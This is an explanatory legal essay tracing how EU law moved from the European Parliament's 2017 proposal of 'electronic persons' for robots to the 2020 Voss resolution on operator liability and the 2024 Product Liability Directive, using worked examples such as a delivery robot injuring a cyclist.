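# How EU law dropped electronic personhood for AI: from the 2020 Voss resolution to the AI Act

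## The 2017 proposal for electronic persons and the objections to it

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", which would themselves owe compensation for the damage they cause. In October 2020 Parliament declared legal personality for AI unnecessary and proposed to hold the people and firms that operate AI systems liable instead.

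Legal personality is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, own assets, and sue and be sued. Humans, whom lawyers call natural persons, have it because they are human, while juridical persons, such as companies, are created by law. A company has its own bank account, signs its own contracts and pays its own debts, and a customer with a grievance sues the company, not its shareholders. The law treats everything else as a thing, including hammers, dogs and, so far, robots. When a thing causes harm, a court looks for a person to hold responsible.

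A victim can claim compensation from that person in several ways. Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a cyclist and breaks her leg. Under fault-based liability, which belongs to national law and varies somewhat between member states, she must prove that someone, such as the courier firm that ran the robot, acted wrongly or carelessly and that this caused her injury. Under strict liability, she has to prove only the damage and the causal link, and the firm pays even if it did everything right. Under product liability, she can claim against the manufacturer and some others in the supply chain. She doesn't have to prove carelessness, but she must prove that the robot was defective, meaning less safe than people could reasonably expect, and that the defect caused her injury. In 2017 the EU's product liability rules still came from a 1985 directive.

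### What Parliament asked for

The proposal appeared in the European Parliament's resolution of 16 February 2017, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which the Luxembourg member Mady Delvaux guided through Parliament. Parliament normally cannot introduce bills, so it relied on Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it ask the Commission, the EU's executive, to propose one. Such a resolution does not make law, and the Commission may decline the request but must give its reasons, as EU Reporter noted in *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for EU wide liability rules* (2017).

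The European Parliament worried that some victims would go uncompensated. It reasoned that existing rules work where a court can trace the harm to a specific human who could have foreseen and avoided it. But a robot that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may do something nobody foresaw. The victim may then find no careless human, and can rely on the 1985 directive only by proving a defect. Parliament concluded that once robots take autonomous decisions, the traditional rules "will not suffice". That goes rather far, because members accepted in the same preamble that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could face strict liability for what a robot does, and strict liability does not require anyone to have been careless.

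Paragraph 59 of the resolution lists options for the Commission to study. Producers or owners might have to buy insurance, as motorists do, and a compensation fund might pay where insurance did not. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund might have limited liability in return. Each robot might have a registration number, so that anyone who dealt with it could look up its fund and the fund's limits. Point (f) is "creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run", under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

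The request was tentative. Paragraph 56 said that responsibility had to lie with a human for the time being, and that the longer a robot's training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. Parliament was also thinking of physical machines. It wanted a common EU definition of a smart robot to include at least minor physical support, which would have excluded chatbots.

The European Parliament passed the whole resolution by 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions, according to the roll call in the official minutes, reproduced in Polish in the Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017). EU Reporter gave the same figures. The Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary in its online database of legislative files, instead gives 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions, which was the result of a separate ballot on whether to keep the word "strictly" in the clause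 about strict liability.

According to the minutes, opponents moved to delete point (f) but lost by 313 votes to 285, with 20 abstentions, so electronic persons stayed in the text. On the same day, 547 members, about nine in ten of those taking part, backed the clause stating that traditional liability rules would fall short. Parliament overwhelmingly agreed that there was a problem but was almost evenly divided on whether electronic personhood was even worth studying as a solution.

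### The case for the status

The argument compares robots to companies, which the law treats as persons because that is convenient, even though a company has no mind, feels nothing and cannot go to prison. In *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, distinguishes instrumental from inherent reasons for granting personality. Instrumental reasons concern usefulness, such as simplifying commerce or making it clear who owes what. Inherent reasons concern moral worth, the idea that an entity deserves recognition for its own sake. Point (f) rested on usefulness alone, so the objection that robots have no feelings does not answer it, just as it would not answer the case for company personality.

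Electronic personhood would help the cyclist by giving her a single defendant. Several firms may be behind the robot, including a manufacturer, a software company, a supplier of training data and a courier firm, and each can blame the others. If the robot were an electronic person with its own assets or insurance policy, she could claim against it and leave the firms to argue about their shares afterwards. Chesterman observes that non-human entities can hold legal personality in part, so a legislature could let a robot hold insurance and be sued without granting it any other legal capacity.

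Some scholars have found a precedent in Roman law. As Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency*, a Roman slave had no legal personality but could trade with a fund called the *peculium*. If the slave acted on the master's direct orders, creditors could recover the whole debt from the master; if the deal merely concerned the fund, they could recover up to the fund's value. Chesterman is unenthusiastic about borrowing from the law of slavery, with good reason. The precedent is also weak on more technical grounds, because the slave could trade with the fund without having legal personality, which suggests that a fund for a robot would not require it either.

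Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "person". Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, distinguish fictional persons such as companies, which the law creates and can abolish, from natural persons, whom the law merely recognises because of facts about them such as their dignity. They use the United Nations term "legal identity" for that recognition, and they hold that nothing can belong to both categories. Chesterman counts New Zealand's Whanganui River among the non-human entities with legal personality. On their account, however, the person in such cases is an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river, and the river itself remains a thing. On that reading, the electronic person proposed in 2017 would have been a registered fund linked to a robot, not the robot itself.

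Alexander and colleagues are sympathetic to treating some future AI systems as subjects of law, because it would keep the law as a whole coherent. People may want to marry companion robots or leave them an inheritance, which is impossible if the robots are legally objects. Yet Alexander and colleagues allow that today's hard liability cases "may be manageable within an object framework". The most ambitious recent argument for AI personality therefore gives little support to the 2017 proposal, which was only about liability.

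### The objections

In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter urging the Commission not to create electronic persons. Cuddy, in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, counted more than 150 signatories from robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics. By 8 June there were 257, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), in which a signatory at Utrecht University explained the decision to sign. The signatories complained that science fiction had distorted Parliament's picture of robots. They also argued that no existing model of legal personality fits a robot, because the human model would give it rights that clash with the European Convention on Human Rights, and the company model requires humans behind the robot to represent and direct it.

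The human-rights argument objects to something Parliament had not proposed. Point (f) would have made robots liable for damage they cause, and it listed no rights for them. The company argument is much better, and Chesterman has since developed it. A company is a group of humans to whom its decisions can ultimately be traced, whereas an AI system is an artefact whose behaviour may be opaque even to its makers. A defender could answer that every electronic person should have a human board, but it would then be hard to distinguish from a company that owns a robot, which anyone can already found. Chesterman accepts the use of such a company, provided that any limit on liability is transparent and the ordinary rules of company law apply. Overall, he holds that most legal systems could grant AI personality, but that none is obliged to and all should refrain for now.

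At a Utrecht seminar prompted by the letter, the EU lawyer Sybe de Vries doubted that the Union had the power to create such a status, RENFORCE Blog reported. Article 114 of the treaty, on which Parliament relied, permits laws needed for the internal market to function. An entirely new civil law regime for robots would be hard to justify on that basis.

Two expert groups appointed by the Commission opposed electronic personhood in 2019. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence urged policymakers not to establish legal personality for AI systems or robots, arguing that it conflicts with human responsibility and creates moral hazard, since people take less care when someone else would bear the loss. The expert group on liability and new technologies concluded that the law does not need a new kind of legal person, because harm from autonomous systems can be attributed to existing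 persons or bodies.

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2020), a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee completed three months before the 2020 resolution, gave the proposal its most careful treatment. Andrea Bertolini, a private-law scholar at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, distinguished two meanings of electronic personality. He rejected outright the idea that a machine could hold rights of its own, because he regarded AI systems as only products of human intellect. But he found no technical ground for ruling out electronic personality as a legal device like the company. It might suit a specific class of applications where the law needs to coordinate many parties whose contributions are hard to separate, ring-fence assets and limit liability, make investors register and disclose their interest, or tax a technology differently. For most if not all existing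 applications, however, he thought other tools preferable. He favoured strict liability for whoever can best control and manage the risk, with that party as the single entry point for litigation. An injured person would then have one defendant to sue, and the legislature would not need to create a new legal person.

Bertolini also disputed Parliament's premise that there is a gap in responsibility, arguing that it is always theoretically possible to identify a human who might be responsible. But he warned that proving which conduct caused the harm would become ever more costly, "if not impossible", and would often leave victims with nothing. On this account, the victim's difficulty is one of proof. A new kind of defendant does not obviously make proof easier, because someone still has to show what the robot did and that it caused the damage.

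### Would the status shield manufacturers?

Critics also feared that manufacturers would use the new person to avoid liability. Chesterman gives the example of a driverless car with legal personality. The manufacturer could tell the victim to claim from the car, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. This objection is decisive against an electronic person without money. Point (f) listed the status separately from the insurance and funds in the rest of paragraph 59, so a legislature could have adopted it without them.

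Parliament clearly intended electronic persons to have funds, though, so a fairer test is an electronic person that must carry insurance. The result depends on whether the status replaces human liability or adds to it. Suppose the policy covers €1 million and the robot causes injuries worth €3 million. If the victims can sue only the electronic person, they bear €2 million of the loss, and the manufacturer pays only the insurance premium. If they can still sue the manufacturer for the rest, the manufacturer is not shielded, and the electronic person is merely the first to pay.

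The European Parliament gave a mixed answer on whether liability should be limited. Paragraph 59 offered limited liability to those who paid into a fund. Paragraph 52 ruled out restricting compensation, except for property damage, on the sole ground that a non-human agent had caused the harm. The two paragraphs are consistent if the cap applies only to property damage, and the clause on registration does mention limits only for that kind of damage. Parliament did not specify who would pay for personal injuries once the fund ran out. It also left open whether contributors would pay once, when the robot went on sale, or throughout its life. A flat one-off fee would give a manufacturer little financial reason to fix a fault it discovered later, whereas premiums that rose with claims would preserve some of that incentive.

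Compulsory funding answers the simplest form of the objection, that an electronic person would have no money to pay victims, but leaves a dispute about caps on liability. The 2019 expert group on liability noted that an electronic person would need its own funds, that these would in practice cap what victims could recover, and that claimants would then try to reach the humans behind it, as they already do with companies. Compulsory funding also removes most of the reason for the status. Insurers pay for harm caused by cars even though cars are not legal persons. Once insurance is compulsory, personality adds little for the victim beyond a defendant to name in the claim.

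An AI system can also shield people from liability when it has no legal personality. Mukherjee and Chang, writing mainly about American law, describe a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system starts further AI agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user can plausibly deny having intended or foreseen any copying. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat the system's observable goals, predictions and safety features as evidence of the intent, foresight and care of the people who built and used it, without giving the system legal personality. Idaho and Utah have barred AI personhood by statute, but this does not help victims prove intent, foresight or lack of care.

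## What Parliament decided in 2020: no legal personality, liability for operators

On 20 October 2020, the European Parliament dropped the idea of electronic personhood in its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). The text is known as the "Voss resolution" because it was drafted by Axel Voss, a German member from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). Members adopted it by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary. In 2017, a proposal to delete electronic persons had failed by 28 votes. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the 2020 vote was on a whole resolution that mostly concerned other things, but only 25 members opposed a text that rejected electronic personhood.

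Like its predecessor, the Voss resolution was a request to the Commission under Article 225 and changed no law. Parliament attached a full fifteen-article draft of the regulation it wanted. A regulation applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive requires each state to write its own implementing law. The Commission never proposed this regulation and instead proposed a fault-based directive in 2022.

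### The reasons for refusing personality

Parliament set out its main argument in paragraph 7 of the resolution. It accepted that an AI system may technically cause harm, but held that such harm is "nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems", so it was "not necessary" to give AI systems legal personality. It also conceded that opacity and autonomy could make it very difficult, or even impossible, to trace a harmful act to a specific human input or design decision. It concluded that courts need not do so, because the law can make the people who create, maintain or control the risk pay for the resulting harm.

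When Voss presented his draft in May 2020, he said in the EPP Group's *Strict liability rules for high-risk Artificial Intelligence systems* (2020) that those who deploy self-driving cars or parcel drones should pay even without fault, "much like the owner of a car or a dangerous animal". An animal's owner can be held liable without the animal being a legal person.

In Voss's May draft, the paragraph corresponding to paragraph 7 said that harm is "always" the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with an AI system, and it did not mention legal personality. The final version, adopted in October, weakened "always" to "nearly always" but added the refusal of legal personality.

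The other passage is recital 6 of the attached regulation, which Voss's draft already contained in almost the same words. In it, Parliament asks that any change in the law start from the premise that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience" and exist only to serve people. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and do not create duties on their own. None of the regulation's fifteen articles forbids legal personality for AI, so even if the EU had enacted the regulation unchanged, it would have contained only a statement of principle, not a prohibition.

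Parliament adopted two other resolutions on AI that day. One, *Intellectual property rights for the development of artificial intelligence technologies* (2020), passed by 612 votes to 66 with 12 abstentions. It also refused legal personality for AI, but for a different reason. Members feared that personality would weaken the motivation of human creators, and they wanted only natural or legal persons to own rights in creative work. This argument about ownership has no bearing on who should be liable for injuries.

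The other was the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), which passed by 559 votes to 44 with 88 abstentions. The text that the legal affairs committee sent to the plenary has no clause on legal personality, but it treats humans and companies as responsible for AI. Developers, deployers and users would be responsible for injury under existing liability rules, and in fields like healthcare the final liability had to fall on "a natural or legal person". This wording is compatible with refusing AI legal personality but doesn't refuse it, because "legal person" includes companies and would also have included electronic persons.

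### Who would pay

The draft regulation makes two kinds of operator liable. A frontend operator has a degree of control over the risk of running the system and benefits from its operation. A backend operator continuously defines the system's features and provides data and essential support, and so also has some control over the risk. If a delivery robot knocks down a cyclist, the courier firm that sent it out is the frontend operator. A software company that keeps updating the robot's navigation, supplies its map data and runs the support desk is the backend operator.

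Voss's draft had made only the "deployer" (roughly the later frontend operator) liable and had left backend operators to the same rules as manufacturers. The final text covers backend operators as well, unless the 1985 directive already applies to them. Parliament reasoned in recital 10 that the firm that supplies the updates may have more control over a sophisticated system than the firm that switches it on. The definition of a backend operator may still exclude some firms. *AI and Civil Liability*, a legal commentary published by the AI-Regulation Chair, raises the case of a company that designs and supports the system but buys the data from a broker. If a backend operator must meet all the criteria in the definition, as the word "and" suggests, that company may not qualify.

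Under Parliament's draft, an injured person's burden of proof would depend on whether the AI system was on a list of high-risk systems. The draft defines a high-risk system as one whose autonomous operation has a significant potential to harm people "in a manner that is random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". Parliament had in mind risks to strangers. Recital 13 contrasts people in a public square, whom nobody can identify in advance, with a surgical patient who has agreed to the use of the system.

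Operators of a listed system are strictly liable. The frontend operator must insure the system's operation, and the backend operator must insure its services. They escape liability only if the harm was caused by force majeure, an extraordinary outside event such as an earthquake, or if the victim, or someone for whom the victim is responsible, is solely to blame. If the victim is partly to blame, the operators owe less.

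Members left the list blank. *AI and Civil Liability* recounts that an earlier committee draft had named unmanned aircraft, vehicles at the two highest levels of automation, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots and autonomous cleaning devices for public places. The Commission would have reviewed the list at least every six months, with advice from a committee of national experts and stakeholders, and could have amended it unless Parliament or the Council of member state governments objected. Regular review is a sensible way to keep up with technology, but the blank list meant that Parliament proposed its strictest rule without deciding to whom it applied.

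For every other system, liability remains fault-based, but the court presumes that the operator was at fault unless the operator proves otherwise. Under Article 8(2), the operator can do so by showing that someone activated the system without the operator's knowledge, even though the operator had taken all reasonable precautions. Alternatively, the operator can prove due diligence by showing that they chose a suitable system for the task, put it properly into operation, monitored it and regularly installed all available updates. Recital 18 makes due diligence easier to prove, because a court should presume that an operator who picked a certified system chose with due care.

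If a hacker interfered with the system and cannot be found or cannot pay, the operator must pay the victim instead. Producers must also give victims and operators information to help establish who is liable. According to the commentary, this is not enough, since a layperson can do little with a robot's data without hiring an expert.

### The autonomy defence

In 2017 Parliament had treated the autonomy of robots as the reason traditional liability rules would fail. By 2020 it saw autonomy mainly as an excuse that operators might use. Recital 7 describes an operator who argues that the harm was outside his or her control because the system acted autonomously. Article 4(3) bars that argument for listed systems, and Article 8(2) bars it for all others. This is the draft's most direct response to the case for electronic persons, because there is less need to make a machine liable if its operator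 cannot use its autonomy as a defence.

The bar on blaming a system's autonomy helps victims of listed systems much more than others. An operator of a listed system cannot plead care either, so it has hardly any defence left. If the delivery robot is unlisted and has taught itself to cut across cycle lanes, the courier firm still cannot argue that the robot acted on its own. But the firm owes the cyclist nothing if it proves that it chose a suitable robot, started it correctly, watched it and installed every update. She would then have to sue the manufacturer and prove a defect. This is close to the situation that worried Parliament in 2017, in which a system does something unforeseen and no human has been careless. The draft leaves that situation largely unchanged for unlisted systems.

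Parliament noticed part of the problem and, in paragraph 21 of the resolution, asked for strict liability where a system the Commission has not yet assessed causes repeated incidents with serious harm. If the Commission then put the system on the list, the listing would apply retroactively from the first such incident. But members did not carry this exception into the articles of the draft regulation, as *AI and Civil Liability* points out. They also did not specify who would decide that incidents had been repeated, or whether two were enough.

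Under strict liability, the cyclist would still have to show that the robot caused her injury. Recital 7 adds that merely operating an autonomous system should not be enough to establish a claim. Causation is easy to prove after a collision in the street but may be very hard to prove when software gave bad advice.

### How much victims would recover

For listed systems, the draft caps compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or significant immaterial harm that leads to a verifiable economic loss. If several people are harmed by the same operation of the same system and their combined claims exceed the cap, Article 5(2) reduces each award in proportion.

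Suppose one operation of a listed system injures three people, who lose €1.5 million, €1 million and €0.5 million. Their losses total €3 million, but the cap is €2 million, so each receives two thirds of their loss.

| Loss | Award | Uncompensated |
|---|---|---|
| €1,500,000 | €1,000,000 | €500,000 |
| €1,000,000 | €666,667 | €333,333 |
| €500,000 | €333,333 | €166,667 |

The operators are jointly and severally liable, so each victim can demand the whole award from any one of them. If the victims choose the frontend operator, which had 30% of the control over the risk, it pays all three, €2 million in total. It can turn to the backend operator only after paying in full. It then recovers 70%, or €1.4 million, and bears the remaining €600,000 itself. If the backend operator is bankrupt, the frontend operator bears the whole €2 million and the victims lose nothing.

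The calculation holds only if the backend operator is not a producer under the 1985 directive. If it is, that directive governs its liability, and the frontend operator can seek redress only under product liability rules, which require the system to have been defective.

Joint liability therefore protects victims very well against disputes among firms, but it does not help them recover the missing €1 million. In recital 5 Parliament declared that victims need a right to "full compensation", which is hard to reconcile with the cap. In recital 16 it justified a low cap on the ground that the regulation concerns harm to a single person from a single operation, whereas product liability may concern a whole product line. Yet Article 5(2) exists because one operation may injure several people. If a driverless bus killed ten passengers, the average award could not exceed €200,000. Compulsory insurance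 would not cover the shortfall, because operators would have to insure only up to the caps.

The draft preserves claims under contracts and product liability law, so the three injured people could sue the manufacturer for the rest of their losses if they could prove a defect. It does not list ordinary fault-based claims against the operator among those it preserves, so it is unclear whether they could recover more from a careless operator. Recital 22 encourages, but does not require, member states to set up temporary compensation funds for exceptional cases in which losses far exceed the caps. In the resolution itself, Parliament rejected a publicly funded scheme at EU level.

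The draft caps compensation only for listed, high-risk systems. For unlisted systems it leaves the amount to national law, which can be generous in countries such as France and Belgium. If the system in the example were unlisted and its operator failed to disprove fault, the three victims might recover the full €3 million. *AI and Civil Liability* concludes that an operator may run less financial risk with a high-risk system than with an ordinary one. That is true of the size of an award but not of the chance of having to pay one, because a careful operator of an unlisted system owes nothing. Victims of a listed system are therefore more likely to receive compensation, but they receive less if their losses are large.

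### The argument that Parliament got it wrong

A month after the vote, De Hert and Papakonstantinou (2020), two legal scholars at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, published *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*. They praised Parliament's analysis of the problems but rejected its solution. They wanted to add a third kind of person to natural and juridical persons, a "digital person" very similar to a juridical one. They write at first that all three resolutions refuse personality, but correctly put the number at two in their conclusion.

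More generally, they object that Parliament patched old law when it should have made new law. They borrow a test from Frits Hondius, a pioneer of European data protection law, who wrote in 1980 that a problem needs new law when no existing branch of law resolves all of it, when it affects broad sections of society for a long time, and when the new law yields principles of constitutional standing. AI plausibly passes this test, but that shows only that it needs new law of some kind. Strict operator liability with compulsory insurance would also have been new law, so the test does not favour personality over what Parliament proposed.

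De Hert and Papakonstantinou's best argument is again that the victim needs a single defendant, and they add that it should be a local one. The developers, deployers and users of an AI system may be in several countries and linked by complex contracts, and an ordinary person cannot work out which of them is liable without expensive legal and technical help. If the AI system had legal personality, the victim could sue it locally. They conclude that personality would increase liability rather than reduce it.

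The draft regulation resolves much of this. The cyclist can claim the full amount from the courier firm without working out how much control each firm had, and the firms must then divide the liability among themselves. Insurance is compulsory for listed systems, so there is money to pay claims. Bertolini prefers a simpler arrangement. In a second study for the legal affairs committee, in July 2025, he again proposed strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator.

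The critics' argument is stronger on the word "locally". A courier firm is usually nearby, but the operator of an online service may be on another continent, and the draft does not require operators to have an office in the EU. Under Recital 19, producers should appoint a representative in the EU, but only to answer requests from operators. Still, legal personality would provide a local defendant only if the law also required the digital person to have a local seat and local assets, and a legislature could impose the same requirements on operators.

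De Hert and Papakonstantinou also object to the mention of conscience in recital 6. They argue that if Parliament meant that an entity without a conscience cannot be a legal person, it was wrong, because companies have no conscience either. Humans run companies, and in their view humans would also run AI. They are right that the law does not require a legal person to have a conscience. But their objection does not affect paragraph 7, which rejects legal personality for AI as unnecessary and does not mention conscience.

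The critics' remaining argument is that legal personality would be flexible. Once AI had it, lawmakers could decide separately in civil, tax, employment, criminal and competition law what follows from that status, as they do for companies. The critics contrast this with the supervisory authorities proposed in the ethics resolution, which they regard as a copy of EU data protection law applied to something far too broad for it. But lawmakers can already write separate rules for AI in each field. Parliament itself treated liability and intellectual property in separate resolutions that October. A common status might save some drafting, but lawmakers would still have to decide how each field treats a digital person, including what tax it owes.

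The two scholars expect the status to bring a period of legal uncertainty and suggest trying it first in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of new rules. They also admit that firms could use it to escape liability, perhaps with self-driving cars or in military operations, and write that the option should perhaps be withdrawn in such cases. This concession weakens their proposal more than they seem to realise. Self-driving cars were Voss's leading example of a high-risk system and are among the AI systems most likely to injure strangers, so a status that has to be withdrawn for them is of little use as a general answer to liability.

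The draft still has gaps: the caps on compensation, the careful operator of an unlisted system, who is not liable, and the cases implied by the word "nearly". Parliament never explained why it changed Voss's "always" to "nearly always". Somebody built every AI system, so "always" was the more accurate description of cause and effect. The change makes more sense as an admission that harm sometimes cannot fairly be attributed to anything a particular person did. In those cases the operator of a listed system would still pay, but the victim of an unlisted system might get nothing. A digital person could compensate that victim only if the law had required someone to fund it beforehand, and a legislature willing to require that could equally make operators insure unlisted systems against harm they did not cause by carelessness.

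## The law now in force: the Product Liability Directive and the AI Act

The EU never enacted the liability rules for AI operators that Parliament requested in 2020. In 2024 it adopted two other laws that deal with harm from AI. The Product Liability Directive replaces the 1985 directive and extends the rules on defective products to software. The AI Act regulates how firms and public bodies build and use AI systems, and authorities can fine those that break its rules.

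### When the new product rules apply

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to turn the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) into national law. The new directive applies to products that go on the EU market or first enter service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products. If a courier firm bought a delivery robot in November 2026 and the robot knocks down a cyclist in 2029, the cyclist must rely on the old rules.

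The new Product Liability Directive originally covered products launched "after 9 December 2026", while the 1985 directive covered only those launched before that day, so neither would have applied to a product launched on 9 December. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the new directive's date to 8 December in May.

The dividing line is less clear for software because the product keeps changing. Under recital 40, a substantial modification counts as a new launch, even if it results from an AI system's own continuous learning. An AI service that started in 2025 would seem to come under the new rules after an update that changes its purpose and creates a new hazard, but not after a routine fix.

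Many member states are late in transposing the directive. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Twelve states had drafts and seven had taken first steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany, which previously had only a draft, passed its law in the Bundestag in October and that the law applies from 9 December.

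The delay matters to victims because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private firms. If a state misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a victim may be able to claim damages from the state for the delay. Both options are worse for victims than an ordinary claim against the manufacturer.

### Who pays, and for what

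Article 4(1) defines software as a product, whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud. Recital 13 treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if nobody develops or supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such code into a commercial product is liable for defects in that code.

Information is not a product, so the Directive does not cover the content of an e-book. A chatbot is software, but if it recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the manufacturer may argue that the harm came from information. The better view is probably that generating safe answers is part of the software's purpose, but the Directive does not settle the point.

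An injured person can sue the manufacturer, which includes any firm that puts its own brand on a product somebody else built. The maker of a defective component is liable too. A digital service that a product needs to work, such as the live traffic data in a navigation system, counts as a component if the manufacturer controls or authorises it. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it back on the market also counts as a manufacturer.

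If the manufacturer is outside the EU, Article 8 also makes the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU liable. If neither exists, the victim can sue the fulfilment company that stores and dispatches the goods. A shop or other distributor is liable only if nobody can identify a responsible firm in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. The same rule covers online marketplaces that lead an average consumer to think that the marketplace itself, or a trader under its control, supplies the product.

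This largely provides the local defendant that De Hert and Papakonstantinou hoped to get from legal personality, but it works better for robots than for online services. When a customer subscribes directly to an AI service from a company abroad, there may be no importer and there will be no warehouse. Unless the company has an authorised representative, she may have to sue it in its own country.

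The directive does not make a firm liable merely for using a defective product. The courier firm in the cyclist's case is liable only if it also built, branded, imported or substantially modified the robot, or if it distributed the robot and failed to name its supplier. Otherwise, any claim against it depends on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. This is the largest difference from the 2020 draft, which placed liability primarily on operators.

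Manufacturers face greater liability than operators would have under Parliament's draft. Article 15 forbids member states to limit what a liable firm owes the victim, and recital 56 rules out financial ceilings like those in the draft. Where several firms are liable, each owes the victim the full amount.

Only natural persons can claim, and only for the kinds of damage in Article 6:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
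- damage to property, except the defective product itself and things used exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally

Compensation covers the financial consequences of such damage, including medical bills and lost income. National law determines whether it also covers pain and suffering. A victim who can restore deleted files from a backup for free may not have suffered any loss. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not create liability on their own, although victims can still use other laws.

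### Systems that change after sale

A product is still defective if it lacks the safety that people can expect, and under Article 7 it is also defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires. Courts must also consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

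This responds fairly directly to the worry that led Parliament to suggest electronic personhood in 2017. If the delivery robot learns on its own to cut across cycle lanes, the manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that no engineer foresaw it.

The cyclist's claim still requires a defect, and an accident does not always prove one. A driverless car might crash half as often as a human driver but make one mistake that almost no human would make. A court would then have to decide whether the car offers the safety that the public can expect. Article 7 lets it either compare the car's overall record with human driving or examine the particular mistake, and that choice could decide many cases.

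Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Article 11(2) removes that defence where the defect comes from software, an update, a connected service or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. The directive does not require it to supply them, but it may have to pay for the damage if it does not.

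The position changes if the manufacturer offers an update and the owner ignores it. Installation is then outside the manufacturer's control, and a court may reduce the owner's award if they were hurt because they carelessly left the update uninstalled. But a hacker's involvement does not reduce what the manufacturer owes if the hacker exploited a vulnerability that made the product defective.

### Proving the claim

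In 2020, Bertolini identified proof as the difficulty. The victim must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but the directive eases this burden in two stages.

The first is disclosure. Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, she can ask the court under Article 9 to order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the material in an understandable form, which may mean compiling a new document. This improves on the 2020 draft, under which victims might have received raw data.

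Article 10 creates rebuttable presumptions. A court presumes a defect if the defendant withholds evidence it should have disclosed, if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage in question, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. The legislators' example of a malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. Once a defect is established, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect.

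The further presumption in Article 10(4) matters most for AI. It applies where, even after disclosure, technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove her case. She then has to show only that the product is likely to be defective, that the defect is a likely cause of the damage, or both, depending on which is too difficult to prove. She does not have to explain how the AI system works or how its workings make her case hard to prove. The defendant can dispute both the difficulty and the defect.

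How much this rule helps claimants will vary from country to country. The European Parliament and Council aimed it at courts that demand a high degree of probability, as German courts do. It may add very little in Ireland, where a claimant already wins by showing that her case is more likely than not, because she must still show that a defect is "likely". Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish draft laws used less demanding words than "excessive difficulties". This may conflict with the directive, since states cannot depart from it unless it expressly lets them.

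Manufacturers keep several defences. For example, they are not liable for a defect that results from complying with the law, or for a product they never put on the market. The development risk defence is the most troublesome for victims of AI. Under it, a manufacturer is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not just what the firm knew.

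This defence is hard to reconcile with the promise that manufacturers remain liable for unexpected behaviour. Learning systems are well known to behave unpredictably, so a firm can hardly claim it was unaware of the general risk. But it might argue that no test available at the time could have revealed the specific flaw. If a court accepted that argument, the victim would get nothing from the manufacturer, which is the kind of outcome Parliament feared in 2017.

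Member states may keep existing rules that exclude the defence, and may add exclusions for specific types of product if the public interest justifies them. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine states that retain the defence in their laws or drafts, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft leaves it out, as Finnish law already does.

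A victim has three years to sue from the time she knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the firm responsible. Her right to sue also expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten years, but an ordinary update does not.

### An injury and a lost payment

Suppose an electronics retailer sells, under its own brand, an AI agent that runs on software from an American developer. A customer lets the agent control her boiler and pay her bills.

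In one case the agent overheats the water and scalds her. She spends €8,000 on treatment and loses €12,000 in wages. She can sue the retailer as the manufacturer, because its brand is on the product, and doesn't have to sue the developer in America. Scalding water from a household tap looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court may well presume a defect. The retailer could rebut the presumption by showing, say, that another company's thermostat failed. But if the retailer could still update the software after the sale, it could not defend itself by arguing that the agent's fault arose after the sale. If the claim succeeds, she recovers the full €20,000, including the lost wages, because they resulted from a physical injury.

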